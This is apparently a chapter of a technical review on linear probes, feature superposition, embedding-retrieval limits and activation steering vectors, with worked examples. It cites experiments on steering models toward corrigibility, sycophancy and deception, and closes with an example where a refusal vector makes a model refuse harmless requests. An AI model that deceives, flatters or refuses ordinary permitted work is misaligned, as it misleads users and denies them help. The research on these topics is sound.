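The meaningless labels are stored in the probe's weights, not in the activations, so Cover's count does not limit how many objectives a vector can carry, and there is no reason to expect adding such a w to the residual stream to produce any particular behaviour. The probe would be right half the time on new examples, which is why researchers report accuracy on examples they left out of training.

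A task usually produces a whole cloud of activations, and a probe for the task has to put all of the cloud on one side. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, use an extension of Cover's count to clouds. The number of randomly labelled clouds that a probe can separate is roughly

d × (1 + 1/R²) / D

where D is the number of directions in which a cloud varies and R is its radius relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. With D = 10 and R = 1, a width of 4,096 has room for about 820 clouds, a tenth of the number of single points. Tighter clouds leave room for more. In the image networks that Chou and colleagues trained, this capacity rose as the networks learned features that were useful for their task.

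A probe can read a property accurately from new examples even if the model doesn't use that property. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) sort claims about features into six levels in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A successful probe supports a claim at the second level, that a certain kind of decoder can recover the feature. Claiming that the feature affects behaviour requires changing it inside the model and measuring what happens.

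### Information that a probe cannot use

A probe can also fail on a property that the activation determines completely. Suppose two coordinates of an activation are each +1 or −1 at random, and the property is whether they have the same sign. The mutual information between the activation and the property is 1 bit. But each coordinate is positive half the time whether or not the signs match, so no weighted sum of the two gives a better forecast than always forecasting 50%.

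Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the decoder into account. Let V be the set of predictors that someone is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given X, is the best average score that any of them achieves:

H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

The *usable information* is how much X improves on the best forecast made without it:

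I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the two coordinates provide 1 − 1 = 0 usable bits about whether their signs match. For linear predictions of a number with a fixed spread, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance explained.

Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain full information about an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Decrypting them adds usable information but no mutual information. A layer that multiplied the two coordinates would similarly raise the usable information from zero bits to one. So a probe may find a property in layer 20 that it could not find in layer 10, even though the network added no information about it in between.

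When someone steers a model with a vector, the rest of the frozen network decodes it. The network can use information that a linear probe misses and ignore information that the probe finds, so probe accuracy is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well the vector will work.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features in a single number. Each feature is on (1) with a small probability p and otherwise off (0), and the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with two ReLU units recovers both features unless they are on together:

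| f₁, f₂ | Stored number h | ReLU(h), ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, the last row occurs once in 10,000 cases, and the decoder explains 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear prediction explains only 50%, however rare the features are, because a change in h could come from either feature. A probe that only classifies a feature as on or off does much better, since the rule "h is above ½" is right except when both features are on. No decoder can distinguish the last row from the first, because both store the same number.

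In a vector, each feature i has a direction aᵢ and a strength zᵢ, and the activation is the sum of the zᵢaᵢ. A probe bᵢ for feature i then gives

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

The first term is the signal, and the rest is *interference*, a small contribution from every other feature that is on. A vector with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√4,096 = 1/64.

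Suppose 25 other features are on at full strength. Their contributions to the probe have random signs and partly cancel, so the total is typically about √25/64 ≈ 0.08. If they all had the same sign, the total would be 25/64 ≈ 0.39. The typical error grows with the square root of the number of active features, while the worst-case error grows linearly.

### A guarantee for every combination

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows how wide a vector must be for every combination of at most k active features, out of m in total, to be readable. It assumes that features add up linearly, as above.

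With a nonlinear decoder, a width of about k × log(m/k) is enough to recover the feature strengths. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. The decoder searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation, and must repeat this search for each new activation.

A linear decoder uses the same m probes, one per feature, for every activation. Garg and colleagues require each probe's output to be within an error ε of the feature's true strength, for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of about k² × log m is enough and that at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k) is necessary. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width a nonlinear decoder needs and nearly quadruples the width a linear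 decoder needs. For both decoders, the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the width.

The proof that a width of k² × log m is enough uses random directions. At that width, all pairs of directions can have dot products below ε/k, so k active features together add less than ε of interference.

The proof that nothing much narrower works goes as follows:

1. Put all the dot products bᵢ·aⱼ into a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own feature. The rank of the table is at most d, because everything passes through d numbers.
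2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, some probe must therefore respond to another feature by more than ε/k.
3. One such pair does not break the guarantee. But the same argument applies to any group of m/(4k + 1) features, so every group of that size contains an interfering pair.
4. Draw a line between every two features that interfere. By Turán's theorem, a network in which every large group contains a line must have many lines altogether. Some probe then responds too strongly to at least 2k other features.
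5. At least k of these push the probe's result in the same direction. When exactly those k are on, the error is more than k × ε/k = ε.

Garg and colleagues also show that the necessary width stays about the same if features are only on or off and each probe has a bias and a ReLU. The hidden units of the next perceptron are probes of this kind, so the result also limits what one layer can read from a steered activation. Several layers together can act as a nonlinear decoder, to which the limit does not apply. There may also be far more features than a layer has hidden units. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units in each perceptron, so one layer cannot read out a million features at once, even if each is readable on its own.

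### A guarantee for a typical combination

The result looks much better if a small chance of failure is acceptable. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes which k features are on and then draws all m directions at random. If there is no noise, every probe has an error below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, as long as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

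With a million features and a 1% chance of failure, ln(2m/δ) = ln(200,000,000) ≈ 19.1. For a width of 4,096 and an error of 0.5, k can then be at most 4,096 × 0.25/(2 × 19.1) ≈ 26.8, so the guarantee covers 26 simultaneous features. With the same width, number of features and error, and a 1% chance that the draw fails, the random construction of Garg and colleagues covers every combination of up to three features.

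The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of combinations. There are about 10¹²⁹ ways to choose 26 features from a million. If a set of directions fails for 1% of them, a randomly chosen combination is still readable 99% of the time, but about 10¹²⁷ combinations are not. A worst-case guarantee allows no failures, and the k features in the last step of the proof are one of the combinations that fail.

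Neither 3 nor 26 is an upper limit. Vompa's formula adds up the failure chances of all the probes and uses a cautious estimate for each. Replacing that estimate with a normal distribution raises the number from 26 to about 31. In simulations with 64 to 512 dimensions, Vompa found that such an approximation closely matched the failure rates when failures were rare. The formula also counts a failure if any one of a million probes is off by 0.5. If a researcher cares about only one named feature, the same normal approximation allows about 150 features to be on at once. Trained probes could do better still, since Vompa's formula assumes that each probe points exactly along its feature.

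However, not all of the 26 features are available for objectives. An activation also encodes the language, topic and grammar of the text, and every active feature adds interference, even if it isn't being read.

Directions in a trained model aren't random either. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to read. This helps with ordinary text but may cause errors on "Christmas in July". Vompa calls the link between these guarantees and real language models speculative.

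One of Vompa's experiments used a real model, Qwen3 4B. It tested sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Vompa compared an ordinary one, which picks 32 directions in a single step, with one that picks the strongest direction, subtracts it and repeats this up to 32 times. Both explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations. But when Vompa replaced the model's activations with the rewritten ones, its prediction loss rose from 1.98 by 0.10 with the ordinary version and by only 0.04 with the repeated subtraction. This difference was barely visible in the average error on the activations. Another method with repeated steps did no better than the ordinary version, so not every nonlinear decoder helps.

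### A good probe can be a poor steering vector

A feature has a direction that represents it in the activation and a direction that a probe uses to read it, and the two can differ. For example, let "cat" and "happy" have these directions in two dimensions:

a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1)

The probes b_cat = (1, −1) and b_happy = (0, 1) read both features perfectly. Each gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other. Now suppose someone wants to make the model write about cats and adds one of the two cat vectors to the activation:

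| Vector added | Change in the "cat" reading | Change in the "happy" reading |
|---|---|---|
| a_cat, the direction that represents "cat" | +1 | 0 |
| b_cat, the direction of the probe | +2 | −1 |

Adding the probe's direction to the activation makes the text more about cats but also somewhat less happy, because the probe has to point away from "happy" to be unaffected by it.

Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's direction and its probe can point in very different directions. They add one shared component to every feature's direction and a different shared component to every probe. If both components are three times as long as the original vectors, the cosine similarity between a feature and its own probe is only about 0.1, while that between any two features is about 0.9. Reading still works, given enough width, because a probe only has to be nearly at right angles to the directions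 of other features. However, if all these vectors have length 1 and the readings are exact, each feature and its probe must point in the same direction.

This may be one reason researchers often make steering vectors by subtracting the average activations of two sets of texts rather than by copying a probe's weights. If features add up linearly and the two sets differ in only one feature, the difference between the averages is a multiple of that feature's direction.

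To steer towards several objectives, one would add a sum such as 2a_honest + a_concise to the activation. The interference formula applies to this sum as it does to an activation, so the guarantees describe when the next layer can distinguish the objectives, but not whether the model will act on them. Doubling a reading need not make a reply twice as honest, and the activation may already be so large in that direction that later layers no longer respond to an increase.

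### Which combinations can one vector pick out?

Many search engines have a related problem. They turn each document and each query into a single vector, score every document by its dot product with the query, and return the k highest-scoring documents. The question is whether every possible set of k documents has a query that returns it, since users may want any of these sets.

The first version of *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, by Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), used *sign-rank* to set a lower limit on how many numbers each vector needs. Relevance can be written as a table with one row per query and one column per document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it is not. The sign-rank is the lowest rank of any table of numbers with the same pattern of signs. Dot products of vectors with d numbers form a table of rank at most d, and subtracting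 a separate cutoff for each query can raise the rank by one. So d must be at least the sign-rank minus one.

This turns out to be a weak limit for short result lists. An older theorem puts the sign-rank at 2k or less if no query has more than k relevant documents, however many documents there are. With k = 1, even two dimensions are enough. Give document number t the vector (t, t²) and the query for document i the vector (2i, −1). The score is

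2it − t² = i² − (t − i)²

which is highest at t = i. But with a million documents, the best score for the last one is 10¹² and the runner-up's is 10¹² − 1. Telling them apart takes about 40 bits of precision, and the numbers in a typical language model have 16.

The later version of the paper therefore requires a clear lead. All vectors have length 1, and every relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. Two queries that return different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit in d dimensions. For n documents, this gives

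C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

The same kind of argument that limits how many bits a vector can store also gives a minimum number of dimensions for returning sets of documents. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, returning every possible pair requires at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 at least 425, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296.

These are lower limits, and Weller and colleagues tested how many more dimensions are necessary in practice. They used no text and adjusted the document and query vectors directly, trying to make every pair of documents rank highest for its own query. For each width, they added documents until the optimisation failed. With 100 documents, they needed more than 18 dimensions, while the theoretical minimum is 4. Extrapolating their curve from these small widths to 4,096 dimensions gives a limit of about 250 million documents, so width alone would rarely prevent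 a search engine from returning any given pair.

Real embedding models did far worse than directly optimised vectors. The researchers wrote 46 short descriptions of people and what they like, with 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each of which fits two people. Directly optimised vectors need only 12 dimensions for this task. The best embedding models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, placed fewer than 60% of the right descriptions in their top two. A model that keeps a separate vector for each token found 83.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all the descriptions and queries together, answered every query correctly. The main problem was evidently how the embedding models had learned to use their dimensions, rather than a lack of them.

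### One vector or several

*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, August 2026) showed that one vector is at a much greater disadvantage for some kinds of query. The paper's queries list several requirements and several acceptable ways to meet each, for example "black or cream, and denim or satin". A simple dot product that counts matches gives two points to a black denim jacket, but also to a wool jacket that comes in black and cream, which meets only one of the requirements.

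When a query has several vectors, each requirement can have its own. A document's score is the average of each query vector's best match in the document. Taking the best match works as an "or", since extra matches for the same requirement add nothing. A cutoff on the average works as an "and", because strong matches on other requirements can't make up for failing one.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that using a single vector more cleverly cannot avoid the problem in general. They construct a family of such tasks with m requirements in which the width of a single vector must grow exponentially with m, even with unlimited precision. With several vectors, the total number of values grows only as m⁶. But even with two requirements, each document in their construction has about 772 million on-off attributes, so the theorem does not give a useful minimum width for a task with two colours and two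 fabrics.

They also built a benchmark of 50,000 product descriptions with queries of this form, and tested a model that can output either one vector per text or one per token. After they trained both kinds of output together, using one vector per token put about twice as many of the right products in the top two results as using a single vector. The comparison doesn't hold storage constant, because the single vector has 2,048 numbers, while a 100-token description gets 12,800 with one vector per token.

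The limits on search apply most directly to a language model's last step, which scores every token by its dot product with the final activation. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and with the same requirement of a clear lead, the theorem of Weller and colleagues rules out making every possible set of k tokens score highest only when k is above about 1,900, so the limit hardly matters for choosing the next token. An offset in a middle layer is less restricted still, because later layers can combine its contents with the input in ways that a single dot product can't.

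Several vectors may also have an advantage over one in steering, but the argument is only an analogy with search. Attention compares the current position with many earlier ones and can give most of its weight to the best match, much like the search score. Worked examples in a prompt provide an activation at each position for attention to compare with. This fits the result of Zheng and colleagues, who could convey the string-length rule only with several vectors. An objective with several conditions, such as helping with a dangerous chemical only if the user works in a laboratory and asks about safe disposal or storage, has the same "and" and "or" structure as the product queries. Nobody has proved that a single offset fails on such an objective, and one might work if the frozen layers already contain the rule and only need a signal to apply it.

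## Why do vectors work for some behaviours and fail for others?

In Llama 2 13B Chat, a steering vector for corrigibility clearly changed the model's multiple-choice answers, while a vector built the same way for sycophancy hardly changed them. Both vectors have 5,120 dimensions, so a lack of dimensions can't explain the difference. Building the vectors by averaging may explain part of it.

### What the average leaves out

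Each pair of contrasting texts gives a shift Δᵢ, the activation with the trait minus the activation without it. The steering vector s is the average of these shifts, so it keeps what they have in common and discards how they vary between examples.

*Directional agreement* measures how well the average represents the individual shifts. It is the average cosine between each shift and the vector:

agreement = average of (Δᵢ·s) / (|Δᵢ| × |s|)

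Here are two sets of four shifts, all of length 5:

| Set | Shifts | Average | Cosines | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | (4, 3), (4, −3), (3, 4), (3, −4) | (3.5, 0) | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Scattered | (4, 3), (4, −3), (−3, 4), (−3, −4) | (0.5, 0) | 0.8, 0.8, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.1 |

In the scattered set, two of the four examples need a negative first number, but the average moves all four in the positive direction. Multiplying the vector by seven gives (3.5, 0), the same offset as in the coherent set. That helps the first two examples but pushes the other two further in the wrong direction.

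If all the shifts have the same length, their agreement equals the length of their average divided by that shared length (here 3.5/5 and 0.5/5). Shifts that disagree cancel out, so their average is a short vector.

### Agreement across 36 behaviours

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that a vector's effect varies widely between inputs, partly because of spurious biases such as a preference for one answer letter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether directional agreement predicts which behaviours respond well to steering.

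The experiment used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions. One set measures short-sightedness, for example by offering the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions.

On about a third of all test questions, the vector made the matching answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Behaviours with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer of these reversals.

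Individual shifts were about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the shifts are equal in length, these ratios correspond to an agreement of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively. So even for the most steerable behaviours, a typical shift was about 60 degrees away from the vector.

Too few examples can't be the main problem, because with an agreement of 0.25, the average of 250 independent pairs should still have a cosine of about 0.97 with the average of infinitely many. The pairs give a good estimate of the average shift, but the individual shifts point in very different directions.

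Low agreement can also have a harmless cause. In the question about money, one text of the pair ends in "B" and the other in "A", so the shift contains the difference in letters as well as in behaviour. If the short-sighted answer is "A" in half of the pairs, the letter differences cancel in the average, but they still lower the agreement.

Braun also tried six other prompt formats, some of which replaced the final answer letter with an instruction or worked examples. In two of these, the shifts agreed so well that a vector from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all the pairs, but steering worked no better. Agreement therefore seems useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format, but raising it by changing the format doesn't make the vector more reliable. The test may have slightly favoured the original format, because all the test questions used it.

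### Distance and spread

A related question is how well activations with the trait separate from those without it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared four measures in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured success by how much the preference for the matching answer rose as they increased the vector's strength.

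The best predictor was a *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance within the two sets:

SNR = |s|² / (variance with the trait + variance without it)

Suppose the activations are one-dimensional, and each of two behaviours has two sets of activations whose averages are 5 apart. For the first behaviour, both sets have a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio is 5²/(1² + 1²) = 12.5. For the second, both have a standard deviation of 10, so the ratio is 5²/(10² + 10²) = 0.125, and the two sets overlap heavily.

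| Measure | Correlation with success, range over six models | Correlation with recovery of the true direction, artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Separability in a few random dimensions | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Number of dimensions in which the shifts vary | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.42 |

The signal-to-noise ratio, pooled across all models, still had a correlation of 0.74 with success after controlling for differences between datasets or layers. It can therefore help in choosing a layer as well as a behaviour.

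The last column comes from artificial activations, which the researchers made by adding a known feature direction to a random mixture of other features. The ratio was high when the average shift pointed along the known direction. It was only weakly related to how many other features were active, and unrelated to how much the features' directions overlapped. This suggests that vectors work when averaging recovers the right direction. However, the artificial data always contained one right direction, while a real behaviour may not have one, and Braun suspects that the least steerable behaviours don't.

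*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) seems to contradict this. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas such as pirates and Marie Curie, and unusual punctuation. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the text expressed each behaviour. The correlation between the average score and the separation of the positive and negative examples was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

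Their measure doesn't account for spread, so both behaviours in the one-dimensional example would have a separation of 5. Raw distance also depends on the number of examples. The expected squared length of an average of n shifts is the squared length of the true shift plus the squared scatter divided by n. With a true length of 3 and a scatter of 20, ten examples give a length of about 7 and a hundred give about 3.6, so the longer vector is a worse estimate of the true shift. Bas and Novak observed the same pattern, with raw distances shrinking and steering improving as they added examples.

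Spread may not be the whole explanation. In Braun's experiments, the vectors for steerable behaviours were longer relative to their shifts, and the shifts tended to be longer too, so even raw distance should have helped predict which behaviours were steerable. But all the prompts had the same multiple-choice format. Shifts from plain to pirate speech and from single to double spacing may differ greatly in length for reasons unrelated to how well steering works.

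The outcome measures also differ. Bas and Novak correlated separation with the final trait score, not with the change the vector caused, so a useless agreeableness vector would score high on a model that is already agreeable. They also describe separation both as a distance between activations and as a difference in trait scores, and the second would not measure geometry. Their result is good evidence against choosing vectors by raw distance, but weak evidence against choosing them by agreement or signal-to-noise ratio.

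### The same method in other models

These predictors mostly compare behaviours. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours ranked similarly by steerability in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model.

Tests on a wider range of models show that how well a vector works depends heavily on the model. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tried Hendel and colleagues' task vectors and Todd and colleagues' function vectors on 11 simple tasks, such as antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translations. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which a vector reached a given fraction of the accuracy the model achieved with five examples in the prompt.

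| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors missed the 90% mark in 80% of combinations. Searching for better settings reduced this to 48%, so about two fifths of the failures came from the settings. The search may slightly overstate how well the method works, because it kept the best score out of a very large number of combinations on tests of only 50 word pairs.

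The right settings differed between models. Ten attention heads had been enough in GPT-J, but for capital cities in Mistral 7B, the function vector had no effect until Da Silva and colleagues included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. Instruction training tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. The researchers found no pattern in the models' widths, numbers of layers, vocabularies or types of attention that explained the failures.

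These experiments don't directly test the predictors, because neither kind of vector comes from contrasting texts.

### Dispositions, identities and writing styles

The kind of behaviour matters too. Bas and Novak compared their vectors with a prompt that simply told Llama which persona to adopt. These are the average trait scores out of 100:

| Behaviour | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
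| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as pirates and vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply knowledge. However, Llama scored 89.1 as a public figure when the prompt gave it the name, so the knowledge was in the weights and the vector failed to bring it out. With a prompt, the model can attend to the words "Marie Curie" at every step, while the vector can act only through the layers after layer 15. Bas and Novak tried no other layer, and adding the vector earlier might work better.

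Writing preferences allow a finer comparison because they are numerous and fairly easy to judge. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing preferences in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tuned each vector's layer and strength to get as much of the trait as possible while keeping the text coherent.

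Six traits were among the ten most effective in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, a formal tone, an informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six were among the ten least effective in both: rhyme, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer structure, third-person narration and conditional sentences. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

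Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble what the models already tend to write. This makes sense because the vector adds the same offset at every token. Formality can affect every word, while rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line and depends on how an earlier line ended. But vectors also worked for rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis, which appear only in some places. A constant offset can make a question more likely everywhere while the frozen model determines where one fits, but it can't specify which sound to rhyme with.

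### Moving a vector to another task

The researchers tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, and then used them for writing emails and summaries. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, where a personal style may be less natural. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models. But tweet style, one of the weakest traits on the original questions, became much stronger.

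Some of the change may come from the scoring, because one language model judged the original answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and a different one judged the emails and summaries on a scale from −2 to 2. But a change of judge would not easily explain why some traits got stronger while others got weaker. More likely, the original vectors contained something about the short questions as well as the trait, because the average kept whatever the examples had in common, and all of them were answers to short questions.

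### Combining vectors

People usually want more than one trait in a piece of writing. Subbiah and colleagues combined two vectors in several ways and measured both traits on the original type of question. The vectors had scored about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama when applied one at a time.

| Method | Qwen: average trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: average trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
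| Remove the overlap, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Put each in a different layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average, with tuned strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Trait scores fell by at least 15 points with every method. Most methods that added the vectors at their tuned strengths also pushed the text's coherence score below 75, the researchers' threshold for coherent text. With four traits, most methods produced emails and summaries that showed the traits weakly or not at all.

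Part of this loss comes from averaging. Averaging two vectors halves the strength of each, and averaging four reduces it to a quarter. The researchers kept the overall multiplier fixed, which also explains why text from the equal-length averages became more coherent as they added traits. They suggest increasing the multiplier with the number of traits.

Dilution can't explain the first two rows, where each vector kept most or all of its strength. Removing the overlap makes the two vectors orthogonal, but later layers can still use the same hidden units to respond to both. Overlap between directions, as in the last chapter's examples of features in superposition, is therefore only one way that two objectives can interfere with each other.

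### Different vectors with the same effect

When a vector does work, it is tempting to read it as the model's own representation of the trait. A small example shows the problem. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and adding (v₁, v₂, v₃) changes two output scores by

(v₁ + v₂, v₃)

The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, yet both change the scores by (1, 0). Adding their difference, (1, −1, 0), has no effect on the output. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell whether the first vector, the second, or a mixture such as (3, −2, 0) was added.

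Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a theorem. For a prompt x, let J(x) be the matrix that says how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. For a small strength α, steering changes the scores by approximately α × J(x)v. The theorem assumes that

- the network is smooth enough for this approximation,
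- the prompts vary enough to reveal differences in the trait, and
- changing the activation has at least some effect on the output.

If the rank of J is also lower than the width d, there is a direction v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Adding any multiple of v₀ to v does not change its effect, so infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour.

The proof assumes that the silent directions are the same for every prompt, but J(x) changes with x. A direction that is silent for one prompt may affect the output for another, and there may be no direction that is silent for all of them. The rank also need not be below the width, since a model with a width of 4,096 can have more than 100,000 output scores. In a real model, it is more plausible that many directions have a small effect than that any has exactly none.

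Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. Adding random vectors of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, but that length may be short compared with the steering vector. When the researchers made the random vectors as long as the steering vector, they changed the output scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had. These directions therefore affect the output, but they have little to do with formality or truthfulness, or at least with the classifiers that measured them.

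The test therefore supports a narrower claim than the theorem does, that vectors can differ a lot and still get the same score on one trait. Braun's results with seven prompt formats also support this. Vectors for the same behaviour had similar average effects even when they were nearly orthogonal, with cosines as low as 0.07. Their effects on individual questions were often only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated, so two vectors with the same average effect can evidently succeed on different inputs.

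Even if the network responded to only one direction u, many mutually orthogonal vectors could produce the same behaviour. A hundred of them could each have a cosine of 0.1 with u, and each would have the same effect as u if it were ten times as long. A successful vector must have a component that the network responds to, but that component may be a small part of the vector.

One could look for the shortest vector with a given effect. In the example with three numbers, it is (½, ½, 0), which contains nothing silent. This identifies the direction that later layers read, which can differ from the feature's own direction, as the "cat" and "happy" example showed. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest adding requirements, such as sparsity or the same effect in different settings, but have not tested whether these single out one vector.

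### Activations that no prompt produces

The basic theorem in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation, covers random vectors. A real steering vector is not random, since it comes from the same model's activations. A further theorem covers vectors made by subtracting averages. It assumes

- smooth nonlinearities,
- weights that began as random draws from a continuous distribution and went through a finite number of training steps, and
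- a fixed set of texts, with at least two on each side of the subtraction.

The probability of an exact match is then zero again, because a model has only a finite number of possible prompts. Their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, so a shifted activation will almost never land on one.

The requirement of two texts per side rules out an obvious exception. If the vector is the activation for text A minus the activation for text B, adding it to the activation for B gives exactly the activation for A. When each side is an average, the sum no longer matches exactly. One could still choose a vector that gives a match at one token, but by another theorem the match will almost surely fail at the next.

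The theorems concern only exact matches, so the evidence that steered activations are far from natural ones comes from a search in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. At each position, the researchers tried every token in the vocabulary and compared the resulting activation with the target. This search recovered the original prompt exactly from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token.

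The closest token was usually the one in the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. So the steered activation still resembled the original, but no single-token change would have moved it the same way. The search covered only prompts of the original length. The theorems also ignore rounding, which could make exact matches possible, although a test with weights rounded to four bits found none either.

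Given these results, the effect of adding a vector is weak evidence that the vector follows a direction the model uses when it reads text. The vector may still follow such a direction, and steering may still be useful. A vector called "honesty" should also give higher readings on new, unsteered texts that are honest, across different topics and formats. Directional agreement and signal-to-noise ratio help because they come from unsteered activations, but neither can separate honesty from something that always accompanies it in the examples, such as a longer reply.

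## When does a compact vector lose what alignment needs?

Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful requests and about 2% of harmless ones, which correspond to natural log-odds of 0 and −4. A developer adds a vector that raises the log-odds of refusing by 4 for every request. The model then refuses 98% of harmful requests, but also 50% of harmless ones. The developer wanted the model to refuse harmful requests, but the vector made it more likely to refuse any request.

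| Added to the log-odds | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

A weaker offset gives a better compromise, but the two kinds of request stay 4 apart in log-odds at every strength because the offset shifts both by the same amount. Similarly, making a smoke alarm more sensitive catches more fires but also causes more false alarms. The example uses the additive equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas, with two kinds of input instead of one.

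### When the frozen layers supply the condition

A real network can respond to the same offset differently for different inputs. Suppose a hidden unit in a later layer computes

u = ReLU(x − 1 + v)

where x is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and v is what the offset adds to this unit's input. The layers after it add 4u to the log-odds of refusing. With v = 0, the unit is off for both kinds of request. With v = 1, it outputs 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so the model refuses 98% of the harmful requests and still only 2% of the harmless ones. With v = 2, the outputs are 2 and 1, and the model is back to refusing half of the harmless requests. So a constant offset can have a conditional effect, but only within a limited range of strengths.

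This works only if the model already computes x and has a unit close enough to its threshold. Models often compute something like x. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, harmful and harmless requests differ by about five standard deviations along a harmfulness direction. That direction has a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction, so adding a refusal vector leaves the information about harm mostly intact. But later layers may not use that information to limit the vector's effect.

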